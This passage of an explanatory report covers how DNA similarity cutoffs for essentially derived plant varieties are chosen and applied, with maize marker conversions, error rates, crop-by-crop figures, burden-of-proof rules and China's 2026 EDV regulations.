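|---|---|---|
| 163 SSRs | not given | 0.031 |
| 384 SNPs | 0.95 | 0.012 |
| 768 SNPs | 0.98 | 0.008 |
| 1,536 SNPs | 0.98 | 0.006 |
| 3,072 SNPs | 0.99 | 0.004 |

The standard deviations for SNPs shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of markers, as the formula for independent markers predicts. They are somewhat lower than the formula gives for a similarity of 0.90, perhaps because the markers were evenly spaced and each smaller set was part of the full one.

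Finally, the experts plotted the SNP distance of each pair against its SSR distance and fitted a straight line, which had a slope of 0.5 and explained 94 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.94). SSR distances of 18 and 10 per cent therefore became SNP distances of 9 and 5 per cent, which moved the similarity cutoffs from 82 and 90 per cent to 91 and 95 per cent. Rousselle and colleagues found that pairs stayed on the same side of the new cutoffs with up to 20 per cent of the data missing.

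The experts intended the new cutoffs to pick out the same plants as the old ones, though the numbers look stricter. The distances halved because unrelated lines are less likely to differ at a SNP than at an SSR. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the frequencies of a marker's alleles, two unrelated pure lines differ there with probability 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + ...), which is called expected heterozygosity. It is 0.8 for an SSR with five equally common alleles and at most 0.5 for a SNP with two alleles. Nelson and colleagues reported an average of 0.65 for the 163 French SSRs and between 0.34 and 0.40 for their larger SNP sets, measured on the same 26 lines.

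Suppose a breeder's line has three quarters of its genome from the initial variety and one quarter from an unrelated plant. Only the unrelated quarter can differ from the initial variety. If it differs at 65 per cent of SSRs, the overall SSR distance is about 0.25 × 0.65, or 16 per cent. If it differs at 35 per cent of SNPs, the overall SNP distance is about 9 per cent. The same line is therefore about 84 per cent similar to the initial variety by SSRs and 91 per cent by SNPs, although 75 per cent of its genome comes from that variety.

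So a similarity of 91 per cent does not mean that a variety inherited 91 per cent of its genome from the initial variety. If the other parent is available, a laboratory can estimate the inherited share directly. Heckenberger's formula divides the distance between the new line and the initial variety by the distance between the two parents, then subtracts the result from 1. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Parameters for Defining “Essentially Derived Varieties” of Maize Inbred Lines*, made a similar estimate using only SNPs where the parents differed. They traced 96 per cent of one disease-resistant line to its main parent, a little more than the 94 per cent expected after three backcrosses. But a breeder who suspects copying usually has no access to the rival's pedigree, and without the other parent has to rely on overall similarity.

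Two measures can also fit well across all pairs but poorly among close relatives, which are the pairs that matter in a dispute. Heckenberger found a correlation of 0.97 between SSR and AFLP distances for 946 pairs of maize samples. For pairs of samples from the same line, the correlation was only 0.07, or 0.55 without two outlying lines. The 34 pairs of close relatives made the ISF study less vulnerable to this problem, but a fitted line is still an average, and some pairs near a cutoff will have crossed it.

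The conversion applies only to maize and to these marker sets. In *Identification of essentially derived varieties obtained from biparental crosses of homozygous lines*, Heckenberger, Muminović and colleagues (2006) found considerable differences between AFLP and SSR distances for unrelated maize lines, again because AFLPs vary less. Even two SSR protocols may give different results. In *North American study on essential derivation in maize*, Kahler, Kahler and colleagues (2010) compared the American and French protocols, whose marker sets partly overlapped, on 30 American lines and obtained an R² of 0.79.

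### Variation within a line and between laboratories

Seed of the same variety can also differ genetically between samples. Heckenberger collected two to five samples of each of nine maize inbred lines, from different years or from different breeders who maintained them. He also collected two samples of each of five doubled haploid lines, which breeders make by doubling a single set of chromosomes, so all the plants in a line should be genetically identical. Measured with 100 SSRs, samples of the same inbred line differed by 2.9 per cent on average, and by 12 per cent in one case. Samples of the same doubled haploid line differed by 0.1 per cent on average.

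A distance of 12 per cent means a similarity of 88 per cent, which is below the upper SSR cutoff for maize. Yet the line had passed a field inspection for uniformity and a test of its seed proteins. Heckenberger attributed much of the variation to genes that were not yet fixed when breeders first separated their stocks, and warned that the choice of sample could make a true EDV look independent or vice versa.

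Samples of the same line can also differ when they are compared using SNPs. Yan and colleagues used a chip with 56,000 SNPs to compare six pairs of samples, each pair from the same Chinese maize line. Three pairs differed at less than 0.5 per cent of SNPs, but the others differed at 6.0, 6.2 and 13.2 per cent. Plants in the 28 samples tested had two different alleles at an average of 1.03 per cent of SNPs, although inbred lines should ideally have none. This leftover variation explained some of the differences, and Yan and colleagues suggest mutations and stray pollen as further causes. The pair that differed at 13.2 per cent of SNPs consisted of seed from 2011 and 2016. If the ISF cutoff applied to this chip, those two samples would be too different to raise any suspicion of derivation, even though they come from the same line.

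Laboratories also introduce errors. The largest AFLP distance Heckenberger found between samples of one line was 12.4 per cent. Both samples came from the same seed lot of a doubled haploid line, but the enzymes had not fully cut the DNA of one of them. SSRs showed no difference between the two. He recommended repeating laboratory tests in EDV disputes because the cost is small compared with what is at stake in court. Rival AFLP results later became an issue in litigation over *Gypsophila*, a cut flower.

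Heckenberger also cites a network of European laboratories whose measurements of the same SSR fragments differed by up to two letters, enough to look like one extra repeat of a two-letter motif. In sugar beet, researchers who repeated every step of an AFLP analysis reproduced 97.6 per cent of the bands, although other studies came close to 100. An error of 2.4 per cent hardly matters for distant varieties, but it is more than half the 4 per cent difference at the lettuce cutoff. Among close relatives, random errors mostly create false differences, because there are few real ones to hide, so they tend to favour the breeder accused of copying.

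### Public, repeatable and evenly spread markers

ISF requires markers that are freely available and repeatable, so that an independent laboratory can check the result. It also required its maize SSRs to have at least three alleles each, be evenly distributed and lie more than five units apart on the genetic map. The 3,072 SNPs are public too, and ISF points out that newer chips or full sequencing can read the same positions. The number of markers needed depends on their quality. *Evaluation of the numbers of single nucleotide polymorphisms* (Nelson, Kahler and colleagues, 2011) found that two to three times as many SNPs as SSRs were enough to show how lines were related, if the SNPs were informative and evenly spread.

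Publishing the marker set makes a test easier to check but also easier to evade. A breeder who knows the markers can select offspring that differ from the initial variety at those markers and keep its genome nearly everywhere else. The markers are then no longer a representative sample of the genome, and the standard error does not reflect this bias. Heckenberger saw this risk in the French SSR set and suggested using AFLPs as well, since selecting against particular AFLP bands is harder. Evading 3,072 SNPs would be harder than evading 150 SSRs, because each selected difference brings some neighbouring DNA with it, and a breeder who changes enough of the genome to pass is closer to having bred a new variety. A second, secret marker set would also make evasion harder, but breeders could not check their varieties against it in advance.

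ISF planned to review the maize cutoffs and methods every five years. It also advised keeping the lines that define the cutoffs in long-term storage, so that experts can remeasure them when the technology changes. The agenda of UPOV (2025) included cooperation with the OECD and the International Seed Testing Association on shared marker sets for identifying varieties, as well as the confidentiality and ownership of the resulting data.

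## Choosing the cutoff for each crop

Even with a reliable measure of similarity, breeders have to decide how similar two varieties must be before one is suspected of being derived from the other. If the cutoff is too low, they will accuse people who made an ordinary cross, and if it is too high, a rival can backcross several times to a protected variety and still stay below it. The seed industry's cutoffs range from 0.60 for ryegrass to 0.96 for lettuce, and it has considered 99.95 per cent for the parent lines of tomato hybrids.

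### Three principles

The statisticians Fred van Eeuwijk and John Law described how to choose a cutoff in a 2004 article on lettuce and barley. Borchert, Krueger and Hohe (2008), in *Implementation of a model for identifying Essentially Derived Varieties*, adapted their method for heather and distinguished three principles:

- Under the pedigree principle, breeders decide which kinds of cross are acceptable, work out how similar the resulting lines should be to the initial variety, and put the cutoff above that.
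- Under the tail principle, they measure every pair in a reference set of accepted varieties and put the cutoff near the top of the distribution, for example at the value that 95 per cent of pairs fall below.
- Under the calibration principle, they check the result against plants whose history they know, and adjust the cutoff or the reference set accordingly.

The pedigree principle works only if breeders agree on which crosses are acceptable, and maize breeders did not. Heckenberger reports that those who wanted a high cutoff argued that a single backcross should be allowed, because they read the convention's list of examples as referring to "backcrosses" in the plural. The English text uses "backcrossing", which doesn't specify a number. Those who opposed a high cutoff replied that a breeder who selects with markers can keep up to 95 per cent of the favoured parent's genome after one backcross.

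It also needs accurate breeding records. Borchert and colleagues had no pedigree information for heather, so they could not apply this principle and relied on the other two. They also found registration documents that listed one bud-flowering heather as the product of self-pollinating another, which is impossible because bud-flowering plants have no anthers and so no pollen. Yan and colleagues examined a Chinese maize line recorded as a mutant of a line called 444, and found that 15 per cent of its genome came from elsewhere.

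### The similarity to expect from a cross

Suppose a breeder crosses an initial variety with another plant and develops a pure-breeding line from the offspring. Let p be the share of the line's genome that comes from the initial variety, and s the similarity between the two parents. The line matches the initial variety throughout the share p, and at a proportion s of the markers in the remaining 1 − p, which comes from the other parent. The expected similarity between the line and the initial variety is therefore

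S = p + (1 − p)s

*EDV in Corn* (Bohn, Frisch and colleagues, 2007) uses a slightly rearranged form of the same relation. The relation holds for measures based on the share of matching markers, such as Rogers', but only approximately for Jaccard and Dice.

| Similarity of the parents (s) | Ordinary cross (p = 1/2) | One backcross (p = 3/4) | Two backcrosses (p = 7/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
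| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.975 |

A similarity of 90 per cent may result from one backcross between fairly different parents or from an ordinary cross between similar ones. The lower SSR cutoff for maize is 82 per cent. The average line from an ordinary cross reaches that cutoff, and is suspected of being essentially derived, if its parents are at least 64 per cent alike (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.82). The average line from one backcross falls below the cutoff if the parents are less than 28 per cent alike.

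This matters because breeders seldom cross at random. Yan and colleagues note that modern maize breeding relies on recycling, in which breeders cross a few elite lines to make new ones. As the elite lines become more closely related, s rises, and a fixed cutoff will catch more ordinary crosses even though breeders have not changed their methods.

If both parents are available, Bohn and colleagues recommend simulating many lines from them and setting a cutoff for that case at a chosen error rate. The other parent is usually unavailable, and they then suggest replacing s with the average similarity of unrelated lines. They acknowledge that this errs in both directions. A breeder who crossed lines more alike than average may face a false accusation, while one who backcrossed with a very different donor may go unnoticed.

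### Error rates in simulated and real maize

The formula gives averages, but lines from the same cross inherit different shares of each parent's genome. *Identification of essentially derived varieties with molecular markers* (Heckenberger, Bohn and colleagues, 2005) simulated lines from ordinary crosses and from one or two backcrosses to see how far their similarities to the parent overlapped. The simulations varied the number and length of the chromosomes, the spacing of the markers and the similarity of the parents. The overlap was smaller when chromosomes were longer or more numerous. Denser markers also reduced it, but only down to a limit set by the crop's genetics. A plant with few, short chromosomes inherits its genome in a few large blocks, so chance has a larger effect. Each crop would therefore need its own cutoff even if laboratories could read every letter of DNA.

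In simulated maize whose parents shared no marker alleles, a similarity cutoff of 0.64 wrongly flagged 5 per cent of lines from ordinary crosses and correctly flagged 91 per cent of lines from one backcross. A cutoff of 0.75 wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the ordinary lines but missed half of the backcrossed ones.

Real maize was harder to sort. For his dissertation, Heckenberger compared 220 inbred lines at 100 SSRs. The lines included 163 triplets, each made up of a line and its two parents. Some triplets came from crosses within flint or dent maize, two groups named after their hard and dented kernels, and others from crosses between European and American lines. Unrelated flint lines were on average 42 per cent alike, unrelated dent lines 39 per cent, and the European and American parents 26 per cent.

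He then calculated how cutoffs proposed by various groups would perform. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of lines from ordinary crosses that the cutoff would wrongly flag. The second is the percentage of lines from one backcross that it would catch.

| Similarity cutoff | Proposed by | Flint | Dent | European × American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | American Seed Trade Association | 18 / 92 | 7 / 68 | 15 / 40 |
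| 80% | ASSINSEL, an international breeders' association | 3 / 72 | 1 / 39 | 7 / 19 |
| 85% | SEPROMA, the French maize seed companies | 0 / 36 | 0 / 13 | 1 / 7 |

The industry's eventual figure of 82 per cent lies between the last two rows. On these data, it would rarely flag an ordinary line but would miss most backcrossed dent lines. At 90 per cent, the industry's upper figure, breeders would catch 75 per cent of flint lines from two backcrosses but only 16 per cent of dent lines. The percentages for backcrossed lines are rough because Heckenberger calculated them from smooth curves fitted to only 20 to 29 pairs per group for one backcross and 6 to 17 for two.

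Simulations had overestimated how many backcrossed lines a cutoff would catch. They predicted that an 80 per cent cutoff would catch 81 per cent of backcrossed dent lines, about twice the real proportion. One reason is that lines from a single backcross had kept on average 66 per cent of the favoured parent's genome instead of the expected 75. Heckenberger attributes this to breeders' preference for vigorous plants, which in maize tend to have more mixed ancestry. Breeders also choose parents that are less alike than a random pair from the same group.

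Some of the missed lines may not be errors, because Heckenberger classified lines by breeding method, while UPOV's definition also depends on how much of the initial variety's genome a line keeps. His ordinary crosses produced lines with 25 to 74 per cent of one parent's genome, and his backcrosses 51 to 80 per cent. A backcrossed line with 51 per cent of the initial variety's genome is hardly derived predominantly from it.

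Heckenberger recommended a separate cutoff for each breeding group, because a common one puts breeders who cross within a group at greater risk than those who cross between groups. To make the two kinds of error equally frequent, the cutoff would have to be 76 per cent for flint lines, with 12 per cent errors each way, and 72 per cent for dent lines, with 17 per cent each way. For the European and American crosses it would be 68 per cent, and nearly a third of lines would be misclassified. The industry nevertheless adopted one pair of figures for all maize.

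### Percentiles, sister lines and convergent breeding

The tail principle requires only a list of varieties and their DNA, not their pedigrees. But it flags the same proportion of pairs whether or not anyone has copied. If the cutoff is at the 95th percentile, for example, 5 per cent of the pairs in the reference set exceed it by definition, so breeders need other evidence that those pairs are suspicious.

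In *Statistical Aspects of Essential Derivation*, Law and van Eeuwijk (2003) compared 46 Finnish and British barley varieties using AFLPs and found that about 5 per cent of pairs were more than 95 per cent similar. Most of these pairs were sister lines (selected from the same cross) or varieties from the same breeder that were known to look alike. To relate the 95 per cent figure to breeding practice, they also measured lines from a backcrossing programme. Most lines from one backcross were below 95 per cent, and all those from two were above it. In this family at least, the cutoff that picked out the most similar 5 per cent of variety pairs also largely separated lines from one backcross from lines from two.

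The cutoff also depends on the reference set. The Finnish and British varieties had largely separate distributions of similarity, and Law and van Eeuwijk concluded that breeders must compare varieties from the same country, season or use. Pairs from different groups have low similarities, so including them lowers the percentile cutoff, and more of the ordinary varieties in the more uniform group then fall above it.

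Lettuce breeders adopted the tail principle outright. ISF selected lettuces of three types to cover the most important varieties and as much variation as possible. The 35 varieties of one type form 595 pairs, and 20 of them had a similarity above 0.96, the eventual cutoff. In 18 of those 20, both varieties belonged to the same company. The most similar pair, at 0.9985, were sister lines from the same fourth generation after a cross, and two other pairs were sisters from the same third generation.

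Inheritance alone can make sister lines this similar. Two lines selected independently from one cross inherit the same parent's DNA across about half the genome, so on average they are as similar to each other as either is to a parent. If both descend from a single third-generation plant, inbreeding has already fixed three quarters of the places where the parents differed, and the sisters agree by chance at half of the rest. They match at seven eighths of those places, the same proportion expected between a variety and a line produced by two backcrosses to it. Sisters from a single fourth-generation plant are as similar as a variety and a line produced by three backcrosses to it.

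Similar sister lines within one company don't lead to a lawsuit, but two companies that select from the same public breeding material may end up with a pair like this. Sister lines also affect the cutoff for everyone else. If ISF had left out pairs from the same company, the 95th percentile would have been lower, and more pairs from rival companies might have exceeded it.

Convergent breeding also raises genetic similarity, and heather is an extreme case. Most European varieties now have bud flowers, which stay attractive from August to December because they never open. Breeders obtained many of these varieties by selecting mutants, and they breed new ones by repeated backcrossing. Borchert and colleagues studied 74 heathers, including wild plants from the Lüneburg Heath, where heather breeding apparently began. Almost all of them grouped together at a Dice similarity of 0.80 or higher.

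### Heather, roses and tea

Backcrossing is the normal way to breed bud-flowering heather, so Borchert and colleagues wanted a cutoff high enough that a plant bred by one backcross would not count as essentially derived. They used the 98th percentile of the similarities among 25 reference heathers, a Dice similarity of 0.865. They left known mutants out of the reference set because their very high similarities would have complicated the result. Four pairs of a variety and its recorded mutant all exceeded the cutoff, while similar-looking varieties from different breeders did not.

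This test is less independent than it sounds, because the researchers chose the percentile after extensive trials so that the backcrossed plant would pass, then counted its passing as a proof of concept. The plant's similarity was still slightly above the 0.865 cutoff, and it passed only because they also required the error bars to be above the cutoff before classifying a plant as essentially derived. For testing wild plants, they used a second reference set in which two of the 25 heathers were different, and that change alone raised the cutoff from 0.865 to 0.893. One pair that an earlier, unpublished study had classified as essentially derived now fell below the cutoff, and with so few varieties in the reference set, it is hard to know which result to believe.

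A cutoff is easy to choose for roses. In the European project that also produced the barley results, the most similar pair of roses unrelated by mutation had a Jaccard similarity of 0.77, and the least similar pair within a group of mutants had 0.95. Any cutoff between those values would separate the two kinds of pair. A mutant has a p of almost 1, so the formula gives a similarity close to 1 whatever the value of s. When derived varieties are mutants, breeders need only know how similar independent varieties can be. Independent roses come from a large and varied stock and are much less similar than mutants, but independent heathers can be almost as similar as mutants.

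Li, Li and colleagues (2023) had no cutoff for tea, so in *Preliminary Investigation of Essentially Derived Variety of Tea Tree* they used 0.90, which ISF treats as strong evidence of derivation in maize. They compared 349 Chinese tea trees at 973 SNPs, measuring similarity as the share of identical genotypes. Only 136 of more than 60,000 pairs exceeded 0.90, but from these they classified 22 of the 121 registered varieties as essentially derived.

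Li and colleagues also set a higher cutoff, using six pairs of trees. The trees in each pair belonged to the same variety but grew in different places, and their similarities were between 0.976 and 0.985, so Li and colleagues regarded any similarity of 0.97 or more as indisputable derivation. Nineteen of the 22 varieties met this standard. Two trees this similar are certainly close relatives, but they could be a variety and its mutant, two mutants of a third variety, or the same variety under two names. Li and colleagues treated the variety registered later as the derived one, although registration dates do not show which plant came first. The evidence is weaker still for the three varieties between the two cutoffs, because nobody has tested on tea crosses of known pedigree whether the lower cutoff of 0.90 separates derived from independent varieties.

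### The industry's figures

Bruins's *EDV* (2010) and ISF's later slides list the cutoffs that seed companies had agreed on through ISF. Le Buanec's *EDV in Corn* (2007) reproduces the maize guidelines in full. The table also includes the cutoff that CIOPORA recommends for its members' crops, according to Li and colleagues. All of these cutoffs predate the Chinese government's official ones.

| Crop | Cutoff | Measure | Data | Year |
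|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | 0.96 | Jaccard | AFLPs in three lettuce types | 2004 |
| Oilseed rape | 0.85 | Dice | Four studies, with pooled samples of 40 plants | 2007 |
| Cotton | Over 87.5%, or signs of two or more backcrosses | Coefficient of parentage, from pedigrees | Review of published marker studies | 2007 |
| Maize | 82% and 90% | Rogers | At least 150 SSRs | 2007 |
| Ryegrass | 0.60 | Jaccard | SSRs in pooled samples | By 2010 |
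| Tomato parent lines | 99.95%, considered | Simple matching | 7,720 SNPs | 2010–2011 |
| Ornamentals and fruit | 0.90, recommended | Not named by Li and colleagues | Not given | By 2023 |

Some of the differences between cutoffs come from the similarity formulas. The oilseed rape cutoff of 0.85 by Dice is equivalent to 0.74 by Jaccard, so it is further from the lettuce figure than it looks. Other differences come from the markers. The maize figures of 91 and 95 per cent, for example, are for SNPs.

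The crops differ more. Lettuce pollinates itself, so plants of one variety are nearly identical. Long breeding has also made different varieties similar, so a lower cutoff would flag a large share of those already on the market. Ryegrass plants pollinate one another, and a variety is a population of genetically different plants. Pooled samples from two such populations can differ at many markers even if one variety came from the other, which probably explains the low cutoff for ryegrass.

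Ryegrass breeders had already abandoned one cutoff. Their first rule allowed a breeder to ask for arbitration if the squared Euclidean distance between two varieties, calculated from AFLPs in 60 plants of each, was seven or less. It covered only varieties released after its adoption, which Bruins dates to 2002 and Heckenberger to 1999. Members raised concerns in 2004, and ISF started again with SSRs and a rule that covered existing varieties too.

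For cotton, ISF concluded from the published studies that varieties were too genetically similar for a marker cutoff to be useful, and it used parentage instead. After two backcrosses, a plant is expected to carry 87.5 per cent of the original variety's genome, so cotton breeders applied the pedigree principle directly and allowed one backcross. Without a DNA cutoff, however, the accuser has to find out how the rival bred the plant.

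The tomato cutoff, unlike the others, is used to test whether a company made a hybrid from someone else's parent line. A hybrid inherits one set of chromosomes from each parent line, so at every marker it should have the allele of its true parent. Any mismatch must come from laboratory error, mutation or a parent line that did not breed quite true. A cutoff of 99.95 per cent allows about four mismatches in 7,720 markers.

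ISF's earlier cutoffs for the same suspected conduct were 0.78 for one type of tomato and 0.80 for cherry tomatoes. They were lower than the later 99.95 per cent because ISF had used Dice similarity, which also counts the alleles that the hybrid received from its other parent. If the two parent lines differ at a proportion d of markers, the Dice similarity between a hybrid and its true parent is 2/(2 + d), which is 0.80 when they differ at half of the markers.

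### Who chose the maize cutoffs

Le Buanec describes three national approaches behind the maize cutoffs. French companies measured distances between lines that were already protected. German researchers used simulations and triplets. American breeders compared DNA with known pedigrees, then planned a controlled study of actual breeding methods. ISF commissioned a further study that combined the German statistical model with the French markers. In May 2007, its maize and sorghum section adopted 82 per cent similarity as the level at which derivation "might be a question" and 90 per cent as a strong indication of it.

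Heckenberger's work also had industry backing. Commercial breeders initiated it, and an association of private German plant breeders and the European Union paid for part of it. The group that later converted the figures to SNPs included representatives of Monsanto, DuPont Pioneer, Syngenta, KWS, Limagrain and other seed companies. Such companies own many protected lines, so a low cutoff gives them more claims against rivals, but it also exposes them to claims because they breed from rivals' lines. A company that expects both to make and to face claims has some reason to want a moderate cutoff. A small breeder with few protected lines has more to lose than gain from a low one. The connection to industry was even closer in heather, since Borchert worked for a heather breeder and the cutoff protected that industry's usual method.

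Troyer and Rocheford made the strongest published case for a high maize cutoff in 2002. They argued for 90 per cent or more, with low royalties and a short period of dependence, which Yan and colleagues give as five years. In Heckenberger's summary of their argument, a lower cutoff would make more varieties EDVs, leading to more lawsuits and royalty payments. Money would go to lawyers and accountants instead of breeding, and yields would improve more slowly. Yan and colleagues consider the argument at least partly sound, because so much maize breeding recycles a few good lines.

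ISF, by contrast, favoured a cutoff of about 75 to 80 per cent. It argued that breeders needed a strict rule because new techniques had made cosmetic changes easy. It expected this rule to reward creative breeding without obstructing breeders who improved on existing varieties, and to give breeders and patent owners a basis for balanced agreements.

Heckenberger's data support each side on one point. With a 90 per cent cutoff, most dent lines from two backcrosses would not be flagged, and he considered that cutoff too lenient for them. With an 80 per cent cutoff, only 1 to 3 per cent of ordinary lines within the flint and dent groups would be flagged if their parents were unrelated, which in his data meant about 40 per cent alike. He warned that crosses between related lines would be flagged more often, and these were the crosses that Troyer and Rocheford feared would lead to a flood of claims.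 When two elite lines are 70 per cent alike, the offspring of an ordinary cross between them are on average 85 per cent similar to each parent, which is above the industry's lower cutoff and below the one Troyer and Rocheford proposed.

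## What happens when a variety crosses the cutoff

How much a cutoff's level matters depends on what happens when a variety exceeds it. Some rules require the two breeders to talk, some require the second breeder to prove that the variety is not derived, and under others the similarity figure largely decides the case. For oilseed rape, the seed industry and the Chinese government both use a Dice similarity of 0.85 as the cutoff. Exceeding it leads to negotiations under the industry's guidelines, but in China it leads to a finding of derivation unless the second breeder can prove that the variety is not derived.

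| Rule | Above the cutoff | Below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| ISF, oilseed rape (2007) | The breeders try to settle, and either may ask for arbitration | No presumption of derivation |
| ISF, lettuce (2004) | The breeders try to settle; if they fail, arbitrators may shift the burden of proof | No presumption of derivation |
| ISF, maize (2014) | The second breeder bears the burden of proof | No presumption of derivation |
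| China, ten crops (2026) | EDV, unless the second breeder proves otherwise | Not an EDV |

### From a DNA test to arbitration

In its 2003 position, which UPOV reprinted, ISF started from the ordinary rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it, so the breeder of the initial variety has to show derivation. ISF wanted the burden to move to the second breeder once the first had produced reasonable evidence. It accepted any one of three kinds: strong similarity between the plants themselves, small differences in only a few simply inherited characteristics, or strong genetic similarity, as defined by a cutoff.

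A practical reason for moving the burden is that the second breeder knows how he made the variety, and the first usually doesn't. But whoever bears the burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A breeder who made an ordinary cross and kept no notes would probably win under the usual rule but lose once the burden had moved.

In a lettuce dispute, the first breeder has the two varieties compared under ISF's technical protocol. If their Jaccard similarity is above 0.96, the breeders try to settle amicably. If they can't agree, the first breeder may ask for arbitration, and the arbitrators may shift the burden of proof to the second breeder. He must then supply the relevant information, and the arbitrators may ask him to open his breeding records to an independent expert. Using an independent expert protects him, because the records also show parents and methods that a rival would like to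 know. The oilseed rape guidelines also provide for settlement talks and arbitration, but they do not mention shifting the burden of proof.

ISF advises its members to try conciliation or arbitration before going to court. Khan Niazi, ISF's international agricultural manager, describes in *ISF Views on the Process Related to the Revision of the EXN* the regulation that ISF wrote for arbitrating EDV disputes and its list of 13 international experts who may serve as arbitrators. Arbitration normally needs the consent of both sides, so a dispute with a company outside ISF may go straight to court.

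The second breeder can respond by showing either that he never used the initial variety or anything derived from it, or that he used it without keeping most of its genome, as in an ordinary cross. For maize, ISF also wants the parties to look at the plants' characteristics and at combining ability, which is how well a line performs as a parent of hybrids. If two inbred lines are nearly the same plant, their hybrids with a third line should perform alike. Ryegrass arbitrators may also check whether the claimant's variety is itself an EDV, which would defeat the claim.

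Some maize breeders wanted more certainty than arbitration offers. In 2003 they were working on a contract that divided the similarity scale into three zones:

- in the green zone, the new variety would be free of any claim;
- in the orange zone, the parties would preferably settle a dispute through arbitration;
- in the red zone, the new variety would automatically depend on the initial one.

The contract would bind only the companies that signed it. A signatory whose ordinary cross landed in the red zone would need the other company's consent, even if its records were perfect. A large company might accept this because it would also be the claimant in other disputes, and the errors would roughly cancel out. A small breeder with few protected lines would have less reason to sign.

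ISF did not give boundaries for the zones. Its later pair of maize cutoffs divides the scale in a similar way, but even above the upper cutoff, ISF treats similarity only as a strong indication of derivation. According to UPOV's *Guidelines for the Handling of a Dispute on Essential Derivation of Guidelines* (2007), ISF at first listed a shift in the burden of proof at the lower cutoff, 82 per cent, only as a future amendment. By 2014, ISF had adopted the shift at 91 per cent, the SNP equivalent, so a breeder whose variety crossed the cutoff had to produce a defence.

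Ryegrass breeders also phased in the financial consequences. Companies that joined their 2002 code agreed to claim nothing for EDVs first sold or registered in the code's first two years. For EDVs first sold or registered in the next three years, the owner of the initial variety had to grant a licence at half the normal royalty. This gave breeders time to finish or abandon varieties they already had in development when they joined.

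### UPOV's guidance and Euroseeds' warning

UPOV is more cautious than ISF about shifting the burden of proof. In paragraph 33 of its 2023 notes, UPOV accepts that "in some situations" the first breeder's information "might be used" as a basis for requiring the second to prove that a variety is not essentially derived. The information may concern predominant derivation, conformity in the essential characteristics, or both. The second breeder would then have to supply the variety's breeding history. UPOV does not mention a cutoff in that paragraph, and it leaves each country to decide whether the burden shifts. It also notes that the 1991 Act specifies no role for plant variety offices in these disputes, so the first breeder has to find the suspected variety and pursue the claim.

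European seed companies want the burden of proof to shift at a cutoff, provided the cutoff is not too low. Their association, Euroseeds, warns in *Concept of essentially derived variety (EDV)* (2024) that a low cutoff would lead to more unjustified court cases. Breeders could still prove their innocence, but doing so would take time and money. They might therefore avoid using competitors' varieties, which would limit the breeder's exemption in practice without any change in the law.

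Euroseeds holds that two or more backcrosses make a variety essentially derived, but that one does not. Yet the average maize line from one backcross is about 91 per cent similar to the initial variety, measured by SNPs, even when the other parent is unrelated. Many breeders who have done nothing that requires consent, on Euroseeds' own reading of the law, would therefore reach the maize cutoff and need their records to show that their varieties are not essentially derived.

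### China's rules of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, China's Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs published the first list of crops covered by its EDV rule. The UPOV convention did not require China to adopt such a rule, because China joined under the 1978 Act, which has none. According to Seed World's *China EDV System Begins With First 10 Crops* (2026), amendments to the Seed Law introduced the concept, and regulations in force since June 2025 provided for applying it crop by crop. The breeder's exemption still applies.

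Officials chose ten crops with active breeding programmes and well-developed DNA and field tests. China Daily's *New IP protection to spur crop innovation* (2026) reports that breeders had filed 38,600 applications for variety rights in these crops by the end of 2025, more than a third of all such applications for agricultural plants in China. The list does not include maize, the crop for which the industry has done most of the work on cutoffs.

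The cutoffs depend on the crop and the type of marker. Besides SSRs, the ministry uses multiple nucleotide polymorphism (MNP) markers, short stretches of DNA that each contain several SNPs.

| Crop | Cutoff with MNP markers | Cutoff with SSR markers |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 90% | 88% |
| Wheat | 90% | 90% |
| Foxtail millet | 90% | – |
| Pepper | 90% | – |
| Chinese cabbage | 85% | – |
| Cotton | – | 90% |
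| Peanut | – | 90% |
| Oilseed rape (three species) | – | 85% |
| Broad bean | – | 85% |
| Peach | – | 85% |

These figures come from the translated annex in FAS China's *China Launches Essentially Derived Varieties System with First Set of Ten Crops* (2026), a report by the US Department of Agriculture's staff in Beijing. The report's summary and China Policy's *EDV system for agricultural plants strengthens protection for breeding innovation* both list soybean at 85 per cent instead of Chinese cabbage. Soybean must be a mistake, because it is not among the ten crops. AgNavigator's *‘A landmark achievement’* (2026), like the annex, gives 85 per cent for Chinese cabbage.

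For SSRs, the ministry specifies the Dice formula. It sets a separate cutoff for each type of marker, as the maize experts did when they moved to SNPs, so a rice variety with 89 per cent similarity is above one cutoff and below the other. Wheat has the same cutoff for both, although two types of marker seldom give the same similarity for the same pair of plants. According to FAS China's *China Releases Draft Guidelines and Thresholds* (2026), the ministry published the draft on 20 March and gave the public only a week to comment. The final cutoffs match those in the draft.

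A laboratory that does the DNA tests must hold China's accreditation for seed laboratories, have performed satisfactorily in proficiency tests or comparisons with other laboratories within the past five years, and employ at least five testing specialists with three years' experience. Neither the laboratory nor its staff may breed plants. This excludes seed companies, which have the most experience with these tests but also have an interest in the results. The ministry has recommended 28 organisations for DNA tests, field tests or both.

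*农业植物实质性派生品种判定指南* (2026), the EDV guidelines from China's agriculture ministry (农业农村部), sets out how to decide a dispute. Under the guidelines, a variety bred from a single parent by mutation, genetic modification or gene editing is in principle an EDV. This goes further than UPOV's 2023 notes, which call such varieties only predominantly derived. For a variety with several parents, the decision-maker looks first at the similarity figure and then, "where necessary", at breeding methods, selection and ancestry.

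Breeders often take a rival's hybrid, let it pollinate itself for several generations and select a pure line. It is unclear whether the single-parent rule makes that line an EDV. The line has only one parent, but Euroseeds argues that it is not an EDV because inbreeding discards one of the two alleles wherever they differed in the hybrid. The Chinese list of methods is open-ended and does not mention the practice.

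If no DNA standard exists for a crop, a testing station grows both varieties for one season and compares their characteristics. This comparison has no cutoff, and the new variety is an EDV if derivation caused all the differences. Each of the ten crops has at least one DNA standard, so this procedure will matter mainly for crops the ministry adds later.

### A disputed rice at 91 per cent and at 87 per cent

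Suppose a company holds a Chinese right in a high-yielding rice. A second company starts selling a similar rice that resists blast, a fungal disease. They cannot agree on a licence, so the first company asks the county agriculture authority to mediate. The company could instead go to arbitration or court, where arbitrators or judges would decide whether the second rice is an EDV.

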